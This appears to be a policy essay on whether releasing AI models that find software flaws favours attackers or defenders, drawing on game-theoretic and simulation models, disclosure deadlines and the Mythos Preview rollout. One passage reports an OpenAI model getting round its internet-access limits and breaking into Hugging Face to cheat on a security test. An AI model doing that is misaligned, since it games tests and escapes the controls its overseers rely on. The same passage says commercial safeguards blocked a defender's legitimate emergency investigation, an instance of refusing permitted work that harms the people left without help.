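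Defenders, too, may already know about the danger or may be unable to act on a warning. They also need people to work on a fix, a fix that works, and an affordable way to get it to everyone. Software flaws are relatively easy to fix because the maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. The master-key weakness that Blaze published was much harder to fix because building owners would have had to replace their locks.

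In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many forms of AI misuse would exploit weaknesses that are hard to fix. They gave the example of criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, since nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

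With AI models that find software flaws, the argument is again about software security, where disclosure has worked best. But releasing a model, unlike reporting a flaw, doesn't tell any software maker what to fix.

### More searching on both sides

A better model lets everyone who has it search for flaws more thoroughly. Garfinkel and Dafoe built a simple model of what happens when both sides increase their searching. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. The expected number that attackers have found and defenders have missed is

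A × (N − D) / N

because each flaw the attackers find has a chance of (N − D)/N of having escaped the defenders. The table applies this to a program with ten flaws. Its last column makes the harsher assumption that defenders fix only half of what they find before attackers can use it.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix half |
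|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, extra effort by both sides helps attackers until each side has found half the flaws, and then it helps defenders. At first the two sides find different flaws, so attackers get many that defenders missed. Later the defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so attackers have few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with a border wall, which is of little use while it covers only half the border, because an invader can go round it.

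In the last column, more searching gives attackers more usable flaws all the way to the end, even though defenders eventually find every flaw. So how many flaws defenders fix in time matters at least as much as how many they find. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly points out that the hopeful result assumes organisations with weak security invest in defence at all.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that a flaw found by one side is no more likely to be found by the other. If both sides use the same AI model, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this overlap favours defenders, because it leaves fewer flaws that only attackers know about. But when patching is slow, the overlap also helps attackers, because they are more likely to have found the flaws that defenders are still trying to fix.

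Nobody knows where most software is on this curve, because a count of the flaws found, such as Project Glasswing's, doesn't show how many remain. Searching the same program repeatedly with better and better models would be more informative. If each search finds fewer serious flaws, and programmers aren't adding new ones just as quickly, the program is approaching the end of the curve that favours defenders.

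In some kinds of conflict, growth on both sides may never come to favour the defender. When missiles attack a warship, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect that having more missiles and interceptors will keep favouring the attacker, because interceptors crowded around the ship would hit one another.

### From a flaw to an installed patch

An attacker who finds a flaw has to write an exploit and use it, while a defender who finds the same flaw has to write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for people to install it. An attacker can tolerate an exploit that fails half the time, but the defender can't safely skip testing, because a faulty patch could crash a hospital's computers.

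The patch also gives attackers a second route, because they can work back from it to the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox.

Coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and usually waits 90 days before publishing, gives defenders time for their extra steps. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), it works only if attackers don't already know about the flaw, if the maker can patch it before attackers rediscover it, and if attackers take longer to work out the flaw from the patch than users take to install the patch. AI makes all three conditions harder to meet. *The Oracle's Gambit* therefore proposes a new source of delay, the AI developer's choice of when to release a model.

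### A game with three players

Their model is a game between a developer, a defender and an attacker. The developer moves first and can release a new AI model to everyone, give it to the defender alone for some weeks before general release, or withhold it from both. During the defender's exclusive period, the attacker uses the previous model. If the developer withholds the new model, both sides use the previous one.

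The attacker and defender then compete over up to three flaws for 48 weekly rounds. Each takes one action a week on one flaw, such as looking for it, writing an exploit or testing a patch. Each action has a fixed chance of success that depends on the player's AI model, and a player who fails can try again the next week. Shipping a tested patch takes one week and always succeeds.

An attacker with a working exploit can use it every week until the game ends. Each use does one unit of damage to the defender if nobody has installed the patch, and less as more people install it. Landolt and colleagues assumed that installation takes nine weeks, based on an industry figure of about 63 days for fixing flaws in the software sector. They solved the game backwards from the last week, so that each player makes the best choice given what the other will do. The developer's score is the defender's welfare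 minus a penalty for every week the developer keeps the model from the attacker.

The chances of success came from a panel of language models. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five experts: a defensive specialist, a reverse engineer of malicious software, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona saw benchmark results and the developers' own reports, and estimated the weekly chance of success at five tasks for five AI models. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the panel's average was 7% for finding a flaw, 4% for writing an exploit, 9% for writing a patch and 12% for testing one. For Mythos Preview the figures were 31%, 26%, 31% and 37%. (The fifth task was turning a shipped patch into an exploit, which rose from 6% to 29%.)

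These chances give the average time each side needs for a single flaw. A task with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so adding up the tasks gives these totals, which leave out the attacker's route through the patch:

| Model both sides use | Weeks until the attacker has an exploit | Weeks until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
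| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |

Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of tasks, but in their own figures the defender still ships a patch first, on average, with the two oldest models. The attacker is faster with newer models because the panel of personas thought that exploit writing had become more than six times as likely to succeed, but patch writing and testing only about three times. If the personas overestimated progress on exploits, much of this reversal disappears.

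The delay in installing patches is a firmer reason for concern. With GPT-4o, the last users install the patch about four weeks after the attacker has an exploit, compared with about twelve weeks with Mythos Preview. Landolt and colleagues kept installation time at nine weeks for every model, so it takes up a larger share of the whole process as the other steps get faster.

In the full game, giving both sides Mythos Preview instead of GPT-4o raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from -13.79 to -13.22. A score of -13 is roughly the damage from 13 weeks of attacks on an unpatched flaw. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had only Opus 4.6, the frequency fell to 0.26 and the defender's welfare improved to -9.47. Landolt and colleagues concluded that defenders benefit from being ahead of attackers, and that improving both sides'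 models together helps defenders little.

In the game, the defender ended up slightly better off when both sides had the newest model than when both had the oldest, even though attacks became more common. The result is therefore a reason for defenders to want a new model first, but it doesn't show that releasing a better model to everyone leaves them worse off.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the developer's best choice was to give the defender 24 weeks of exclusive access. Compared with immediate general release, this raised the defender's welfare by 3.48 and cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

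The number of days is much less certain than the direction of the result. With one flaw instead of two, the best period is 12 weeks. It also depends on the charge for delay, which Landolt and colleagues had to choose without public data to base it on. To test the panel's estimates, they drew 150 sets of probabilities around its averages for each new model. Exclusive access came out best in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview and in at least 80% for every earlier step. But the panel's five personas were all played by one language model and probably share its mistakes, so the differences between their answers may understate the real uncertainty.

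### What the game leaves out

The attacker in this game can't get a better model until the developer's exclusive period ends, whether by stealing the weights or by using an equivalent from a rival or foreign laboratory. Landolt and colleagues leave competition between laboratories to future work. The game therefore assumes that premise 1, the reason developers give for hurrying, is false during the exclusive period.

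The game assumes that attackers don't look for substitutes while they wait, which matters over the 168 days it recommends. A delay of that length, starting when Mythos Preview was announced in early April, would have ended in late September. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. If that model counts as an equivalent, the delay would have stopped protecting anyone about a month before it ended, and sophisticated attackers may have found another route even earlier. The delay would still have burdened the developer until it ended. In Commey's model, by contrast, attackers can look for substitutes while they wait.

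The game also has a single defender, who gets the model immediately and can see how far the attacker has got. In real programmes, some defenders get access while others wait, and none can watch the attacker work. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that full visibility makes the defender look more effective, but they argue that the advantage of exclusive access comes from the better model.

As long as defenders have a better model than attackers, they can use the time to release patches. How long that lead lasts depends on the rest of the industry as well as on the developer.

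### The case that defenders gain more

Saxe thinks general release favours defenders, partly because they have more to gain. A skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses by traditional methods, so a better model doesn't help it much. Defenders are already losing, which gives them a strong reason to adopt AI quickly.

Saxe's point that defenders control the software is a good answer to the problem of slow patches. If a company finds and fixes a flaw before it ships a program, it doesn't have to wait for users to install a patch, and attackers can't exploit the flaw or learn about it from the patch. This helps most with new code. For the old software already running in hospitals and factories, defenders still have to find each flaw, write a patch and get it installed.

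Landolt and colleagues' game leaves out the other two advantages Saxe gives defenders, greater numbers and more computing power, because each side takes only one action a week. A software company that could test a hundred patches at once would do much better than the game allows. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that a single person with a superhuman hacking AI could break into almost any system, but that if everyone had one, they would use it to strengthen their systems. Like Saxe, he said defenders would have more computing power, which would let them get more out of the same models.

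Defenders have these advantages as a group, but an attacker needs only one victim. A large cloud company's computing power doesn't protect a water utility's pumps unless the utility uses that company's services or buys its help. Being numerous can even hurt defenders, because every organisation that doesn't protect itself is another possible target.

Restrictions can also hurt defenders directly. Brian Williamson, a technology policy consultant writing for CEPA, an American think tank, described a case from the summer of 2026. To cheat on a security test, an OpenAI model got round its limits on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face turned to commercial models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it investigated the attack with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Williamson concluded that policymakers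 should assume sophisticated attackers will have capable models and should ask whether defenders can get them too.

The case shows that safeguards can stop an honest defender in an emergency, which is a serious drawback. It is weaker evidence for general release, because a company like Hugging Face could have used a less restricted model under a vetting scheme such as OpenAI's if it had enrolled before the attack.

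In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rejected Zuckerberg's argument. He thought it far from certain that billions of people with powerful AI would reach a stable balance, and even less certain that they would reach one without a period of "security carnage" first. Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve gives some support to his second worry, because a program can become less safe before it becomes safer.

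Zuckerberg's case rests on more than security. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) quotes him as saying he worries more about centralization than about any of the specific risks others raise. Someone who shares that priority might accept some advantage for attackers in order to keep power spread out.

Saxe's main evidence is that the predicted disaster hasn't happened. AI tools for deceiving people, such as by writing convincing fraudulent messages, have been widely available for a few years without transforming how attackers work. Saxe also cites threat reports from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that AI was mostly improving existing methods. This is evidence against the gloomier forecasts, but Saxe was writing on 1 July, before the release of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight models that arguably match Mythos Preview.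 The absence of a disaster before then is little evidence of what will happen when everyone has that capability.

Comparing what attackers and defenders do with models of similar strength would give better evidence. Researchers could measure how long attackers take to produce a working exploit and how long most users take to install the patch. They could also check what share of the flaws used in real attacks had already been found by defenders but not yet fixed. If that share is high, another flaw-finding model will help defenders less than faster testing and installation would. If attackers mostly use flaws that no defender had found, the case for wider access to the best models is stronger. The figures should separate large software companies from small organisations, because an average could hide a gain for one and a loss for the other.

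### The fake-news generator as its own detector

Supporters of release have also argued that defenders need the attacker's own tool. The best-known example is Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built it to study the threat before propagandists used such models on a large scale (*Defending Against Neural Fake News*, 2019). It could take a headline about a link between vaccines and autism and write the rest of the article in the style of a chosen newspaper. Human raters found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover had rewritten it.

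Zellers and colleagues then trained several language models to tell Grover's articles from human ones, using 5,000 examples from Grover. A version of Grover adapted for detection was right 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other models. They wrote that "the best defense against Grover turns out to be Grover itself", and took this as a reason to release strong generators. They also argued that withholding the model would achieve little, because an adversary could train one for about $25,000, plus $10,000 to collect the articles.

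In tests of Grover, detection accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector and rose above 98% when the detector was larger. Defenders did best when they had a larger model than the attacker, an advantage they lose when a developer publishes its largest model. With very few examples from the attacker's generator, the detector was about as accurate as chance. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised its accuracy to around 78%, so defenders could get some of the benefit of access without the full model.

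Even a detector that is 92% accurate can flag more real articles than fake ones. Suppose a website checks 1,000 articles, ten of them written by a machine, and the detector is equally accurate on both kinds. It will catch about nine of the ten fakes and wrongly flag about 79 real articles. Zellers and colleagues accepted that people would have to check the results.

Attackers could use the detector too. Shevlane and Dafoe report that when the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A propagandist with a copy could filter articles the same way and publish only those the detector missed. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as a reason not to make the detector freely available.

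Later research weakened the claim that a generator is its own best detector. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) cites a finding that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could accurately detect fake reviews. Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) found in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that smaller models were better at recognising text from many generators, and that it wasn't critical for the detector to resemble the generator. Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* that detectors trained on text from a medium-sized model could also recognise text from its larger version, though no detector worked on every generator.

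Grover was the best detector in its makers' test, but by 2023 that result was a poor basis for a general rule. A developer who says that defenders need a new model should therefore show that a smaller or older one wouldn't do the job. This may be easier to show in cyber security, because a weaker model may never find a given flaw.

### Software and biology

A software maker can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but biology has no equivalent. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, are very difficult to vaccinate against. Publishing a way to make such a virus would help an attacker without bringing defenders closer to a cure. Even when a vaccine is possible, somebody has to test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time.

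Defenders may be unable to counter an attack even with the better AI model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If so, giving defenders access first would help much less than it does in software, because they could spend the extra time looking for a treatment and not find one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites one study suggesting that the balance in biosecurity already favours attackers and that AI may tilt it further. One study is weak evidence about a whole field, but its finding is consistent with defenders being slower to respond in biosecurity than in software.

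Zuckerberg wants wide access to AI for cyber security but makes a partial exception for biology. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* reported him saying that governments and other institutions should coordinate on deploying models responsibly where there are biological risks. In the August essay he wrote that laboratories should keep working to reduce biological and chemical risks in their models. He also wanted governments to control the physical production of harmful materials and to approve new treatments faster. He still expected wider scientific access to make people safer in the long run, and observed that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a significant problem with them.

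Wroe thought the exception undermined the whole strategy. If the most dangerous use needs special treatment, he argued, a balance of power can't be very reliable for more immediate risks such as cyber attacks. That doesn't follow, because a person can consistently favour wide access where defenders can release a fix in weeks and oppose it where they can't. But anyone who makes the exception accepts that giving everyone the same tool isn't a defence in itself, and some computer systems can't be fixed quickly either. If the maker of a hospital scanner has stopped issuing updates, its owner can use the best model to find a flaw and still have no patch to install.

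## How long a head start defenders need

A head start has to last as long as defenders take to find a flaw, write a patch and get people to install it. Security researchers faced the same timing problem before AI models could find flaws, because anyone who reports a flaw privately has to decide how long to keep quiet about it.

### Deadlines for software flaws

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator such as CERT, which sets a publication date, and a vendor, which decides when to issue a patch. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers learn about the flaw before a patch exists. If it never publishes, the vendor takes longer to issue a patch, because a quick one costs more. That delay gives attackers more time to find the flaw themselves. The best deadline is therefore between these extremes, and earlier than the vendor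 would choose.

Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* reports that an earlier version of the model gave the same result when some users didn't install patches. Ozment objected that that version failed to weigh the harm of early publication against the risk of rediscovery. Ozment also describes a model by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues in which no single deadline suited every flaw. The best deadline depended on how hard the patch was to write, how dangerous the flaw was and who used the software.

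The industry settled on a single deadline anyway, usually 90 days. From 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, followed a *90+30 policy* that gave a vendor 90 days to issue a patch. If the vendor met the deadline, the team published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install it. A flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor had only seven days to patch it. CERT's policy gave vendors 45 days, which suggests that the 90-day figure was largely a convention.

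Even 120 days can be too short for a patch to reach everyone. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has fixed a component but the companies that build products from it haven't yet passed the fix on. For example, the maker of a phone chip may finish its patch in a month, but the phone's owner may still have to wait for the phone maker to test and release it.

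Landolt and colleagues set three conditions for coordinated disclosure, one of which was that users install a patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it. By November 2026, Project Zero no longer relied on this condition. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) wrote that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so the extra 30 days gave users a false sense of secrecy. She also wrote that AI had made it more likely that several parties would find the same flaw.

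Project Zero will therefore cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a 30-day deadline for the more serious flaws its researchers report and a 45-day deadline for the rest. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Zorz, 2026) reported that this change takes effect in 2027 and that the reason was again the greater likelihood of rediscovery.

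Both organisations shortened their deadlines because secrecy now protects users for less time, not because defenders need less time. A vendor that needs 60 days to produce a safe patch is worse off under a 30-day deadline unless the deadline makes it work faster. A defender-first window for an AI model can likewise end before defenders have finished.

### Whether finding flaws helps at all

Deadlines are useful only if reporting flaws does more good than harm, which Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted. When a researcher reports a flaw and the vendor patches it, attackers learn about the flaw too, and people who haven't installed the patch suffer attacks that might never have happened. If the researcher keeps quiet, those attacks happen only if an attacker also finds the flaw. That attacker then exploits it secretly for a while, until somebody notices and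 the public attacks follow. In Rescorla's simplest model, reporting reduces the expected harm only if

p × (secret harm + public harm) > public harm

where p is the chance that an attacker would have found the flaw. If the secret and public attacks do equal harm, p has to exceed 50%. If the secret attacks do only a tenth as much harm as the public ones, p has to exceed 91%. Rescorla expected secret exploitation to be fairly limited, because an attacker who uses a flaw widely will eventually hit a system whose administrator is paying attention.

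To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that researchers were using up the supply of flaws, because two people searching the same program are more likely to find the same flaw when few remain. In a public database of flaws, Rescorla found only weak evidence that the supply was shrinking. The most optimistic estimate was that half of the flaws would be found in about two and a half years. Rescorla had limited confidence in these results because the database was of poor quality.

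Ozment replied in 2005 by counting duplicate reports. Between 2002 and 2004, Microsoft credited outside finders for 182 flaws. At least 14 of them, or 7.7%, had two or three independent finders before Microsoft issued a patch. Rediscovery was too common to ignore, but this rate doesn't settle the argument. With p at 7.7%, reporting passes Rescorla's test only if the secret attacks would do at least 12 times as much harm as the public ones. With p at 20%, the higher of the yearly estimates from 2017, the threshold falls to four times. The true p is probably higher than either figure, because a flaw can survive in old software for many years and attackers who find one don't report it to Microsoft.

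AI affects both sides of the inequality. It raises p, which strengthens the case for finding and reporting flaws, but it also helps attackers exploit the flaw a patch reveals before people install the patch, which raises the public harm. Automatic updates reduce that harm. If attackers will have a good flaw-finding model within months, as the race argument assumes, p is high and Rescorla's doubt is much weaker. But if attackers are years away from one, a defender who uses the model to find and publish thousands of flaws may give attackers information they would not otherwise have had. Rescorla noted an exception for flaws that the vendor can fix without revealing them.

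### Who waits longer under restriction

Commey's model compares release policies for a dual-use AI system that a developer has already built. If the developer restricts access, two groups look for substitutes. Sophisticated attackers obtain one at a rate of λS per year, and ordinary defenders outside the developer's programme at a rate of λD. The average wait in years is one divided by the rate, so a rate of 2 means a six-month wait on average. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add. For example, if theft has a rate of 0.5 and a rival's release has a rate of 1.5, the combined rate is 2.

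In the model, each wait is random, with the same chance of success every week however long the group has waited. This simplifies the mathematics but leaves out some common events. For example, a rival's open-weight release could end the wait for attackers and defenders on the same day.

Commey then adds up the time each group has the capability, discounting later years at a rate ρ. Under restriction, a group has the capability for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of this weighted time. With Commey's illustrative values of 0.95 for λS, 0.70 for λD and 0.35 for ρ, attackers have the capability for 73% of the weighted time and defenders for 67%. Although restriction is meant to delay attackers, it delays defenders for longer, and so gives attackers more access time, exactly when λS is greater than λD.

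Releasing a capability gives attackers and defenders access to it immediately, which closes the gap between them but also increases what attackers can do. Comparing the two groups under release is therefore not enough to justify it. We also need to know how much each group gains compared with restriction.

Suppose λS is 2 and λD is 0.5. After a year of restriction, attackers have an 86% chance of having found a substitute, and defenders a 39% chance. Release raises both to 100%, so it adds 14 percentage points for attackers and 61 for defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, defenders gain over four times as much. But if it is five times as useful to attackers, attackers gain slightly more.

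Opportunistic attackers could also reverse the result, because release adds close to 100 percentage points for them. Their number and the harm each could do therefore matter even when λS is far above λD.

### When release becomes the better choice

The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, the less harm a developer prevents by restricting the model. In a simplified version of the model, Commey shows that there can be a threshold for λS, above which publishing the weights is better than restricting access:

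λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is how much worse release would be than restriction if sophisticated attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm those attackers would do if they had the model from the first day.

Suppose, for example, that sophisticated attackers do 100 units of harm in total and ρ is still 0.35. The threshold then depends on the net effect of everything else that release changes, which is better defence and other benefits minus harm by opportunistic attackers and irreversible losses.

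| Net benefit of release, leaving out sophisticated attackers | θ | Release is better if those attackers' average wait is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 34 months |
| 20 | 0.8 | 8.6 months |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.8 months |
| 0 or less | 1 or more | No wait is short enough |

In the second row, an average wait of 8.6 months means that sophisticated attackers would do 80 of their 100 units of harm even under restriction. Release would add the other 20, which exactly cancels its other benefits. (If the net benefit were 100 or more, release would be better even if those attackers could never find a substitute.)

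The last row shows that the race argument is limited even in its most favourable case, where a hostile state already has an equivalent model. The developer can leave that state's attacks out of the comparison because they happen under either policy. But it still has to show that the gain to defenders and other users is greater than the opportunistic misuse and the lasting losses.

Opportunistic attacks and irreversible losses can both move a developer down the table. Thirty units of either would reduce a net benefit of 50 to 20. But opportunistic attacks cause harm year after year, so better defences can reduce it later. Commey counts an irreversible loss once, for harm that persists because nobody can recall published weights. Restriction can also cause sudden large losses, for instance if somebody breaks into the developer's systems or a government takes control of them.

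Commey also finds that safeguards can be useful even if users can remove them. Sophisticated attackers remove them, but many opportunistic attackers don't. In the illustrative case, safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but make the model 13% less useful to defenders. Evaluators would have to measure these two effects separately to judge whether the safeguards are worthwhile.

### The chance of a head start

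In Commey's model of a defender-first window, selected defenders get access on the first day and deploy their protection at a rate μ per year. To get a head start, they have to finish before sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model publicly at time τ. The chance that they do is

μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders finish before attackers obtain a substitute. The second part is the chance that either side succeeds before the window ends. A longer window increases only the second part, which cannot exceed 1.

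The table shows the chance of a head start for three speeds of deployment, assuming λS is 2 per year, which means an average wait of six months for a substitute. Six months is close to the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones on cyber tasks in 2026, but the lag between release dates is only a rough guide to when an attacker has a working substitute.

| Defenders' average deployment time | 3-month window | 6-month window | 12-month window | No time limit |
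|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (μ = 0.5) | 9% | 14% | 18% | 20% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5) | 38% | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 2 months (μ = 6) | 65% | 74% | 75% | 75% |

Deploying faster improves defenders' chance of a head start much more than a longer window does. With a six-month window, defenders who take 4.8 months on average to deploy have about a 50% chance of a head start. Halving their average deployment time would raise that to 69%, while doubling the window would raise it to 55% and extending the window indefinitely would raise it to 56%. Defenders who take two years have a 14% chance with a six-month window and a 20% chance with unlimited time.

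The two months in the fastest row is optimistic, because it is roughly the time Landolt and colleagues assumed for installing a patch after its release. Defenders could achieve it only if they found the flaws, wrote the patches and tested them in almost no time.

These percentages depend on the chance of success being the same every week. If attackers were certain to get a substitute exactly six months after the window opened, for example from an open-weight release on a known date, defenders would have the whole six months without competition. The 4.8-month defenders would then have a 71% chance of success, and the two-year defenders 22%. The formula also has some defenders finishing in the first week, which few could do if they had to test a patch. If every deployment took at least three months but the average stayed at 4.8, their chance would fall from 50% to about 41%. The slow defenders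 do much worse than the fast ones under either assumption about attackers.

The formula also covers only the defenders in the programme. If they run a third of the vulnerable computers and deploy on half of those in time, the programme protects a sixth of all vulnerable computers before attackers have the capability. Adding defenders helps, but less if the new ones are small organisations that deploy slowly.

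Early access still helps defenders who miss the head start. A hospital that finishes its patches a month after attackers catch up is exposed for that month and protected afterwards. Even without a head start, a long window may be useful because it postpones opportunistic attacks and the irreversible effects of publishing weights. But Commey proves that if a head start is the only benefit and waiting has a downside, the best window gets shorter as attackers find substitutes faster. A developer worried about fast-moving rivals therefore can't simply plan a longer window.

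Commey recommends tying the wider release to what defenders have achieved, such as tested patches, protection for the open-source components that other programs depend on, and help for organisations that couldn't deploy a patch alone. A fixed date doesn't show whether any of this has been done. But attackers won't wait for defenders to reach these milestones. If defenders are still unprepared when an equivalent open-weight model appears, further delay mainly holds back opportunistic attackers who can't yet use that model.

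### Comparing four release policies

Commey also built a fuller computer model and used it to compare four policies. Controlled access keeps the AI model on the developer's computers or behind a vetting scheme. The defender-first window gives the AI model to selected defenders and later publishes its weights with safeguards. The other two policies publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with minimal restrictions. The computer model assumes that a large advantage for attackers over defenders does disproportionately more harm than a small one.

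With Commey's illustrative values, the defender-first window did slightly better than safeguarded open weights, and both did much better than the other options. The best window lasted 1.72 years. Commey warns against treating this length as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum.

Commey then varied 13 inputs at once, including the speed of substitution, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of deployment. The computer spread 2,048 combinations across a chosen range for each input and found the best policy for each combination. Repeating this with wider ranges gave noticeably different results:

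| Policy | Share of combinations where it was best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | about 24% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, controlled access was best in only 7.7% of combinations. Its share more than quadrupled between the narrowest and widest ranges, even though only the ranges had changed.

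This is why the shares are not probabilities. Nobody has shown that the 2,048 combinations are equally likely or that the ranges are correct, so a result of 43.6% doesn't mean that safeguarded open weights have a 43.6% chance of being the right choice. An analyst who includes more cases with severe misuse will find controlled access best more often. The defender-first window was best in 642 combinations, but in 118 of those it won by a margin that Commey treats as negligible.

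Controlled access was best 2.5% of the time in the quarter of combinations with the least opportunistic misuse, and 38.2% of the time in the quarter with the most. It was best 25.3% of the time in the quarter where attackers' substitution was slowest, and 12.9% in the quarter where it was fastest. The share for safeguarded open weights rose from 26.8% to 60.4% as the assumed defensive benefit of having many independent users increased. At least in this simulation, the case for controlled access depended more on the amount of misuse by low-skilled attackers than on the speed of sophisticated ones, although the race argument is mostly about the speed of sophisticated attackers.

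Commey's model assumes that openness has an advantage apart from any effect on security. Its illustrative values give safeguarded open weights over four times the yearly benefit of controlled access, for things such as privacy, competition and local control. The simulation varied the size of this advantage but always kept the policies' benefits in the same order, an order that Commey calls the model's most consequential structural assumption. Controlled access was best in 31.5% of combinations when the advantage was in its lowest quarter, and in 6.5% when it was in its highest.

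In Commey's comparison, the defender-first window always ends with published weights. A developer that admits vetted defenders first and later offers everyone monitored access, without ever publishing the weights, would count as using controlled access throughout. The simulation therefore can't show whether such a developer should open its service to the public after three months or after a year, a choice that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI may well face.

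A developer may also prefer a different policy from the one that is best for society. If it sells access to its model, it has a financial reason to keep the weights private even when that gives defenders no extra time. A company that wants its model to become an industry standard has a reason to publish the weights even if the resulting attacks harm other people.

### What nobody has measured

Commey doesn't use the model to recommend a policy for any real release, because its main inputs are unknown. As of September 2026, these six quantities remained unmeasured:

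1. how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route;
2. how long different kinds of defenders take to obtain one that they can legally use, and what it costs them;
3. how long defenders take to turn access into tested protection that is running on real systems;
4. how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
5. how much extra defence comes from wider participation, and how the cost of turning the capability into protection compares with the cost of turning it into attacks;
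6. how often a developer's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether the defender can keep sensitive evidence on its own computers.

The benchmark lags in the previous sections don't fill the first gap, partly because many attackers can't run the largest open-weight models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI processors for running Kimi K3, which a well-funded group could rent but a lone criminal might struggle to afford. But an attacker who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open one.

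Developers could measure the third and sixth quantities, because they know when each partner received access and which requests their safeguards refused. Partners would have to add the dates they tested and installed each patch. A count of flaws found isn't enough to estimate μ. The White House set up the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in July 2026 to pass AI-assisted findings to defenders. The clearinghouse announced that it had begun receiving and ranking flaws but gave no repair times, according to Commey.

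The first and fourth quantities are harder to measure because they concern attackers, who have no reason to report when they obtained a model or whether they could have managed without it. Investigators can sometimes recover this information from seized files, as researchers did with the young man in Addis Ababa, but such cases over-represent attackers careless enough to be caught. A developer will therefore probably have to choose a release date with a fairly good estimate of μ and a poor one of λS.

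## What happened when defenders got access first

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to a test of the race argument. Selected defenders had the model for about 20 weeks before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the first open-weight model that arguably matched it. Anthropic has published running totals of the flaws its models found in open-source software and the number that maintainers fixed, which give a rough measure of how much defenders got done.

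### The model and the terms

In the weeks before the announcement on 7 April, Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

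Outside tests supported the claim that the model was unusual. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called it "a step up over previous frontier models" and reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute couldn't determine whether the model could do much against a well-defended system.

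Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it had no reliable way to stop people misusing it. In May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from causing severe harm. It planned to develop better safeguards on a less dangerous model, then release models of this class to the public.

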